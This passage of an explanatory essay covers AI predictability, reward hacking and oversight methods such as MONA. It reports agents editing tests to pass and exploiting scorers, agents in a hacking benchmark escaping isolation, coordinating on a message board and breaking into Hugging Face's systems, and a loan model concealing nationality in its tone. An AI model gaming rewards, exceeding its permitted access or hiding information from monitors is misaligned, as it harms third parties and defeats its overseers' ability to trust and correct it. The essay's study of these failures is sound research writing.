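with both totals taken over a set of questions. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, and the tasks included science questions and programming problems.

Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or, in the programming tasks, with the number of actions. Harder questions tend to require longer reasoning, so difficulty could explain this pattern. Hägele and colleagues therefore split the answers to each question into two halves by reasoning length. The half with longer reasoning had much higher error-incoherence, although accuracy was about the same in both.

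This is the best direct evidence for the fourth premise, but it doesn't show that extra reasoning causes the inconsistency. A model may write more when it is already confused. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget instead, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. They suggest that a larger budget allows more backtracking and correction.

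Error-incoherence is also a share of the error, so it can rise while the answers become more consistent:

| | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 25% |
| Stronger model | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 75% |

In this invented example, the stronger model varies less and is right more often, but its remaining mistakes are less consistent. Hägele and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen3 models. As the models got larger, both error and error-incoherence fell on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error fell while error-incoherence tended to rise, though this trend was noisy.

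They also measured variation directly in answers to open-ended safety questions, which had no designated correct answer. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how widely the lists were scattered. The scatter increased with the average length of the reasoning. Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time to one question about being disconnected. But the increase in scatter may be because questions that call for long reasoning allow a wider range of reasonable answers.

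Averaging several answers makes the result more stable. With o4-mini on science questions, averaging up to 32 answers reduced variance in proportion to the number averaged but left bias unchanged. Averaging is practical for exam questions but rarely for an agent that acts in the world, because the agent usually can't undo its actions and try again.

High variance in a model's answers mainly makes it harder to predict which mistake the model will make. A developer who has seen a model get the same question wrong 30 times can predict the next mistake if the model always chose B, but not if it switched among three wrong answers. The developer may still have a good estimate of how often the model will be wrong.

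### Predicting a model from its explanations

An observer can also try to predict a model's behaviour from its own explanations. Suppose a model advises a 70-year-old patient to see a doctor and explains that age was the deciding factor. Someone who believes this explanation would expect different advice for a 25-year-old with the same symptoms. Researchers can test this prediction by changing the age and running the model again.

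*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a test in which a predictor sees a question, the model's answer and a changed version of the question, then predicts the model's answer to the changed version. The predictor does this first without the model's explanation and then with it, and the explanation's value is the improvement in accuracy. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses this kind of two-stage test with both people and language models as predictors.

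*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested how well five language models of very different strengths could predict the behaviour of two Qwen models, with 8 billion and 397 billion parameters. Predictors given explanations from the ordinary Qwen models were no more accurate than those given the transcript alone. After the Qwen models were trained to explain themselves better, their explanations helped the weak predictors but made the strong ones less accurate, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Mayne and colleagues had found in another 2026 study that explanations improved predictions, perhaps because they used different tasks.

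These explanations came after the model's behavior, but written reasoning comes before the answer and can help produce it, so it may be more useful. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) has a predictor read a model's reasoning on one question and forecast the model's answer to another. The predictor is told not to assume that the model will answer correctly, even if the question looks simple. Assuming success is the best available forecast for Deep Blue, but predicting an unreliable model requires knowing its particular weaknesses. Legible reasoning doesn't always reveal these, because it can leave out what influenced the model.

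### What has to be known about the goal

Sutskever's claim holds for the steps of a system's reasoning, but not for outcomes in general. As the reasoning gets longer, and as the system's ability exceeds that of the person watching, that person can foresee less of its path in detail. New strategies make the steps harder to foresee until people or other programs learn them, but the steps can be unpredictable without them. Sutskever expected reasoning systems to make fewer mistakes, which would make their results easier to predict on a task with a clear right answer.

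Yudkowsky's confidence about reaching the airport depends on believing that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get him there, and knows the city. Tests can provide evidence about a system's ability and knowledge, at least in situations like those tested. In chess, the rules define the goal. Outside games, developers know what they rewarded during training, but the system may be aiming at something else.

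*Vingean uncertainty* suggests inferring a system's goal from its past results. If its varied actions keep producing the same simple consequence, that consequence may be its goal. This is reasonable evidence, but several goals can fit the same record. A driver who has taken a passenger to the airport twenty times may have been heading for the cheap petrol station next to it. The passenger would have predicted all twenty arrivals correctly, and would discover the mistake only when a flight left from a different airport.

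## When the unforeseen strategy serves the wrong goal or fails

Developers have more control than the airport passenger because they choose what training rewards. But training strengthens any behaviour that scores well, including behaviour they did not foresee. If a model fails most of its attempts at a programming task but passes once by altering the tests, GRPO reinforces that attempt as strongly as it would a correct solution. Researchers call earning reward in a way the designers did not intend "reward hacking".

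In Go, the rules define winning completely, so a move that makes winning more likely is a good move, however odd it looks. Most tasks have a less exact reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, point out that a baffling strategy with a high score may then be a good one that people had missed, or a bad one that led to situations where the reward no longer measures what the designers wanted. The designers can't tell which it is from the score alone, and they can penalise a bad strategy only after they have thought of it or seen it.

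### A boat race and a battle

The best-known case of a program exploiting its score comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained a program to play it, using the in-game score as the reward, as was standard practice. Dharna and colleagues recount that the researchers assumed the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race.

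The program found a lagoon where its boat could turn in circles and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet the program scored 20% more on average than human players. Reading the reward rule alone would not have revealed the problem, because the trick also depended on where the targets stood and how quickly they came back.

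In another case, the reward was right but the environment had a flaw. Researchers trained agents to fight small battles in StarCraft II, with a separate agent controlling each unit, and expected them to learn to coordinate their attacks. The rewards went up, and the researchers thought training was going as planned until they watched some battles. Jakob Foerster, who also led the work on LOLA, says the agents had learned to run out of the area in which the researchers' software controlled them. StarCraft's built-in computer player then took over and was good enough to win, which earned the reward. The researchers fixed this by changing what happened at the boundary.

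### Cheating by language models

The text used to train language models describes a good deal of cheating, such as students copying answers and programmers editing a failing test to make it pass. A base model therefore probably has much better coverage of such hacks than of a new algorithm.

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes ImpossibleBench, a benchmark that measures cheating directly. Its programming tasks have tests that contradict the written instructions, so an agent can pass every test only by breaking a rule. This makes cheating easy to count, but only the kind that the benchmark's designers had thought of.

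OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that reward hacking occurs in all current frontier language models. Most of the cheating OpenAI sees is simple, such as finding the answer on a public website or in a project's version history. In a more elaborate case, an agent in training had to recreate a program that it could test but not read. It exploited a flaw in the set-up to reach the original program, copied it and received a reward, so training reinforced this behavior.

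OpenAI reviewed millions of records from training and evaluation to see how common such behaviour was. In one training run, the model probed its environment in forbidden ways more often as training went on. OpenAI had adjusted its monitor to look for such probing, and it chose that run because the run had contributed to a model that later misbehaved badly. The increase is therefore good evidence that training can encourage elaborate cheating, but weak evidence of how often it does.

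Faulty tasks probably make the problem worse. OpenAI tries to repair them but says it can't ensure, at the scale of its training, that every task can be solved in the intended way. One agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files that it couldn't open because it had no internet access. Only hacks can earn rewards on an impossible task, whereas on an ordinary one they compete with honest solutions that earn rewards too.

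### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must break into software through a specified flaw and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran the agents on isolated computers and meant them to work separately.

About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents broke into parts of its production systems and obtained some private data. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with Redwood Research, which works on AI safety.

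OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls attempts to look up solutions online a primary driver of the attack. METR found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up their message board, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But some had read the paper introducing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. They looked for ways to make a cheat appear legitimate, and hoped to find clues in records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face. OpenAI also describes this reasoning, so the two accounts differ mostly in emphasis.

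OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting their flags, and the attack did not improve their scores. An observer who knew how the scorer worked and assumed that the agents were trying to maximize their scores would have expected them to stop once they had the flags. To foresee the attack, the observer would also have needed to know that the agents were wrong about the scorer.

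Impossible tasks played a large part in what happened. Of the 898 tasks, there were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. A task from that group was about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700. OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the message board. This fits Sutskever's claim that reasoning makes systems less predictable, although an agent that works for longer also has more chances to find the board.

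Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical, and most of those joined anyway. A few refused. Redwood Research counted 533 agents on the board while the attack was growing, and over 90% of them quickly took part. The group's behavior would have been easier to predict than any one agent's, even though nearly all of the agents ran the same model.

OpenAI did not anticipate the attack, which it describes as the first known case of a group of AI agents mounting one without authorisation. But the company had seen parts of the behaviour before. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that it missed some signs and failed to act on others. On 12 May, an agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file. Later that month, an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access. In late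 June, staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run and decided they didn't need to stop it. The people who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand what the message board meant. Someone who had put these observations together could probably have predicted more cheating and more contact between agents, though perhaps not an attack on another company.

The incident is better evidence about OpenAI's models than about its products, because OpenAI had switched off several safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. In a later test, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. The details of the agents' motives are also somewhat uncertain, because the outside investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two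 models involved, to read the records.

### Whether anyone could have foreseen the hacks

Little of what the agents did required ideas that people didn't already have. People also break into computers, pass answers to each other and try to guess how an examiner marks. Ten years earlier, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had predicted that reward hacking would become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex.

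Researchers can expect reward hacks without knowing where they will appear. Three years after the CoastRunners result, the StarCraft researchers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units, including units whose shields grow back. The agents learned to let the shields recover and then damage them again, instead of finishing off the enemy. The CoastRunners agent had exploited targets that reappeared in the same way. The researchers could have predicted the problem from that earlier case, but apparently noticed it only when they saw it happen.

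Developers can't always prevent a hack even when they know what kind to expect. OpenAI knew that its models cheated and had isolated the agents, but the agents got out through previously unknown software flaws. A general ban on shortcuts would also be hard to write, because developers often want clever shortcuts. A KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving away from its starting point, gives little protection against familiar kinds of cheating, because the starting model already assigns them fairly high probability.

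Some hacks are much harder to foresee. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that learned to play NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987. Its task was to find the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. The researchers chose this task because it seemed to require fighting, planning and long-term survival, and earlier programs had often failed at it. Their agent succeeded 40% of the time.

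The agent never left the first level. It hunted for a creature called a yellow mold, killed it and ate it, which made the character hallucinate. During a hallucination, every monster keeps changing its appearance at random. Eventually a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle, and the reward function counted the task as complete. Earlier programs had not found this trick. The researchers suspect that theirs did because it explored better and so reached rarer parts of the game.

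NetHack players have long known about hallucination, but they had no reason to use it this way, since meeting an imaginary Oracle gains them nothing. Records of human play are a poor guide to such hacks because people were never trying to earn that reward. Someone reading the scoring code might have thought of this one by asking what else could put an Oracle symbol beside the player.

An older experiment, which used a search modelled on evolution instead of reinforcement learning, went further from human practice. The researchers wanted a circuit that would produce a steady electrical wave. To force an unusual design, they left out the capacitors that such circuits normally need, but they did not foresee that the search would produce a radio receiver. It picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers, and some of these signals were steady enough to score well during the test, which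 lasted two thousandths of a second.

So a hack can surprise a system's designers whether or not it is new. Most known hacks by language models are familiar, as expected if training mainly reinforces what the base model could already write. OpenAI reports that hacks are becoming more complex as models improve, which will make individual cases harder to predict even if the general kinds stay the same.

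### Superhuman Go programs that lose to bad play

A system with the right goal can also fail in ways that nobody expects. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo, the Go program that Shin and colleagues used to grade professionals. These programs did not play Go well, but they won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings by luring it into serious blunders.

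The main attack, which researchers call cyclic, involves a group of stones that forms a ring. It also works against other superhuman programs that the attacker never trained against, so the weakness isn't limited to KataGo. Human experts can learn the attack and consistently beat these programs without a computer's help. The weakness probably persisted because programs that learn by playing strong copies of themselves rarely encounter such odd play.

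Anyone who had predicted these games from the players' general strength would have been wrong nearly every time. KataGo's strength is still a good guide to its results against ordinary opponents, but no one could have used it to predict how the program would fail. KataGo therefore had outcome predictability against normal play but very little failure predictability. Once people understood the attack, they could easily predict the failure and even cause it on demand.

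KataGo's developer then added examples of the attacks to the program's training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested this defense using attackers trained further against the improved versions.

| KataGo version | Simulations per move | Games won by a new cyclic attack |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

These rates are well below 97%, so the extra training helped. But the May version still lost more than half its games, even when running about 40 times as many simulations per move as AlphaGo Zero did in training. Another attack worked differently, by inducing KataGo to give away two stones. The developers had still not removed the failure, even though they knew exactly what kind to look for and the game has fixed rules.

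### Rewarding only what an overseer can judge in advance

Farquhar and colleagues propose a way to stop training from reinforcing long plans that nobody understands. Their method, called MONA, changes which rewards count towards each step. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the credit for step *i* includes everything that follows:

*r*ᵢ + γ*r*ᵢ₊₁ + γ²*r*ᵢ₊₂ + …

where *r* is the reward at each step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. MONA replaces all the later terms with an overseer's approval:

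*r*ᵢ + approvalᵢ

The overseer, who may be a person or another model, judges how useful each step seems for the rest of the task, without seeing what it leads to. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only through steps that looked sensible to the overseer beforehand.

In their programming experiment, a small Gemini model first wrote tests for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned one reward for correct tests, even if they covered very little, and another for code that passed. Suppose thorough tests earn 1 and the code then passes 60% of them, for a total of 1.6. Trivial tests also earn 1, but the code passes all of them, for a total of 2. Ordinary training therefore favours trivial tests. Under MONA, the test-writing step earns only 1 for either kind, so training doesn't favour the trivial ones.

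The results matched this reasoning in ten training runs of each kind. The ordinary models got higher measured rewards than the MONA models but did worse on a separate set of good tests.

In another experiment, a model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan from the rewritten text alone. Farquhar and colleagues had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. After ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality. Its rewrites never mentioned nationality but conveyed it through tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and the same figures more doubtfully when the applicant was English. The MONA model scored about as high as a model can without using nationality.

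The penalty that a second model gave for any mention of nationality probably didn't cause the hiding, though the result looks like a model learning to evade a monitor. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded such mentions instead, and the model still hid the information in its tone. Farquhar and colleagues think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training began.

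MONA stops working if the approval depends on results. When the researchers based approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model later made, the loan model learned to signal nationality to that copy. MONA also doesn't prevent single-step hacks, such as writing code that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. And an agent still has an incentive to make a step look better to the overseer than it is.

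These experiments used two-step tasks for the language models and a simple grid world for longer plans, whereas many of the agents in the Hugging Face incident produced millions of tokens each. An overseer of such an agent would have to judge either a vast number of small steps or a few very large ones, which are harder to judge.

MONA can also prevent an agent from learning good strategies. Farquhar and colleagues say that move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve with MONA, because its benefits surprised people. A MONA agent could still do better than an imitator, since an overseer can recognise a good step without having thought of it. But an overseer would probably have marked down move 37 in March 2016, when some players thought it was a mistake. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, for which they think better monitoring is enough. They developed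 it for much more capable systems, whose plans people may be unable to check.

The strategies MONA allows depend on what the overseer knows. A Go player today might well approve a shoulder hit on the fifth line, but only because a program trained on the results of its games has already shown that the move can work.
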